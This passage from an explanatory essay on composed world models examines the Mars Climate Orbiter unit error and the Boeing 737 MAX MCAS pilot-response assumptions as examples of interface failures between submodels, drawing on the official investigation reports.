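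A program that compared only the written statements would have missed the unit error, because the file's specification and the navigators' requirements both used newton-seconds. A range check might also have missed it, since a push 4.45 times too small can still look plausible. To catch the error, the program would have needed the software to attach a unit to each number as it was calculated, or the software's output for a test firing whose correct value was known. To catch the wrong firing rate, it would have needed the rate that the spacecraft engineers predicted and the rate that the navigators assumed.

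Format errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that the model was underestimating the pushes. The evidence was hard to interpret because the Doppler shift of the radio signal shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. As the spacecraft approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The calculation from Doppler data alone consistently put the path closer to the planet than the other two did, but the navigators did not resolve the discrepancy.

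The spacecraft itself calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. NASA's investigators thought comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error, but the navigators didn't learn that the results existed until long after launch. The navigators also discussed conflicts in the data by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems.

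After the last course correction, the navigators expected the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. During the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 kilometres, but when engineers later repeated the calculation with the right units, they got 57 kilometres.

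This case applies directly to composed world models, because the navigators' trajectory model was itself a composite model of part of the world. The thruster submodel sent it a number with the wrong meaning, a mismatch like the one Davis illustrated with "the temperature". JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review of the failure of the next Mars mission, recommends measuring such small forces during the flight to check the assumed values. Measuring the total push over a few weeks could reveal a wrong unit or a wrong firing rate, even if nobody suspected either.

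### The assumed pilot in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The reading activated MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

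Boeing had considered unwanted activation when it assessed the design. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this assessment, and its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind it. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, and that this would not require exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that pilots would immediately trim the aircraft to remove the extra force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions agreed with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

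Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, explains that a "major" classification did not require a detailed analysis of possible faults and allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

The assumption about pilots also included a response time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, describes the calculation, which allowed a pilot one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds.

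The review found no studies to support these times. The guidance behind them was meant for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, the captain reacted to the first activation within two or three seconds. But according to KNKT, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

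Boeing tested the hazard by having pilots fly a simulator, but the test differed from the accidents in several ways.

| | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the stabiliser's movement | Testers commanded it directly | False sensor reading |
| Signs of trouble | Turning trim wheel, heavier control column, dropping nose | The same signs, plus a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude |
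| Maximum movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Number of activations | One | Several, and more than 20 on the Lion Air flight |

The figure of 0.6 degrees comes from KNKT, which found that nobody had simulated the larger movement that Boeing later allowed at low speeds. The NTSB gives an account more favourable to Boeing, in which pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same classification. The investigators agree that the tests left out the sensor failure and the warnings it causes.

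Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots respond to the movement regardless of its cause. But the cause mattered, because the same false reading also set off the other warnings. The NTSB found that several simultaneous alerts can increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts.

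The assumption failed at the interface between the aircraft and its pilots, the cockpit. The sensor affected the pilots both through MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, and through the warnings. Boeing's test included only the path through MCAS. A world model would contain the same error if its builders validated a submodel of pilots with one warning at a time, then joined it to an aircraft model in which one fault triggers several. The engineers of the Millennium Bridge had similarly measured how people walk on a floor that stays still.

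Unlike the missing trajectory on Ariane 5, the assumption about pilots was written down, in both Boeing's assessment and the FAA's guidance, but it wasn't limited to cases without competing alerts. A program that checked the statement as written would have approved it for any cause of the movement. To reject it, the program would have needed a list of the signs present in the supporting tests and a list of all the alerts that each sensor fault can trigger. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all such alerts, which would produce the second list, though the contest about the falling ball suggests that this list may be hard to complete.

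A much simpler check could have compared the tested stabiliser movement, 0.6 degrees if KNKT is right about the tests, with the permitted 2.5 degrees. That check would have needed current documents, and Boeing did not update all of its safety documents after raising the limit. The change was important because the stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without a correction were enough to reach the end of its travel.

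Boeing later changed the software so that both sensors must agree, MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. It also updated the pilots' manuals and training. The software changes make safety depend less on how quickly pilots diagnose a fault, much as a limit on price changes would make the district depend less on how households respond.

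### How much accidents can prove

These accidents show that such failures can happen in projects with extensive reviews. Like the studies of coupled solvers, they are a selection of failures. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the reused components and assumed responses that worked.

The reports contain a few figures that give context for the failures, but none of them counts interfaces or the assumptions made at each, so they cannot be used to estimate how often composition fails. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential problems. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners had one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. KNKT reports that the control-column shaker activated 25 times during or shortly after take-off on Boeing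 737s in 17 years, mostly because the angle sensor failed. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, so this is about one activation per 10 million hours.

Violations that cause no harm can also go unrecorded. The Lion Air captain who landed safely reported the airspeed and altitude problems but left out the shaking control column and the use of the cut-out switches. A manager treated the reported problems as routine. Investigators studied that flight in detail because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

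Knowing the outcome makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The Doppler calculations for the Mars Climate Orbiter seem decisive to a reader who knows that the spacecraft was too low. To judge how strong a warning they were at the time, we would need to know how often similar discrepancies on other missions were harmless. The board's second report drew on some successful missions as well as failed ones, which is a step towards that comparison.

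What counts as the root cause also depends on the definition. NASA's rules define it as the first action or failure to act in the chain of events that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. Under this definition, the board named the wrong unit as the only root cause and listed inadequate checking of the ground software as a contributing cause. For someone studying composition, the inadequate checking may be the more useful finding, because adequate checking would have caught other errors too.

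Investigators can also disagree about the same accident. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's response that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. Both views are compatible with a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond. A pilot submodel has to predict what crews will do when many alarms are going off, and the existence of a procedure that could have saved the aircraft does not establish that most crews would have followed it in time.
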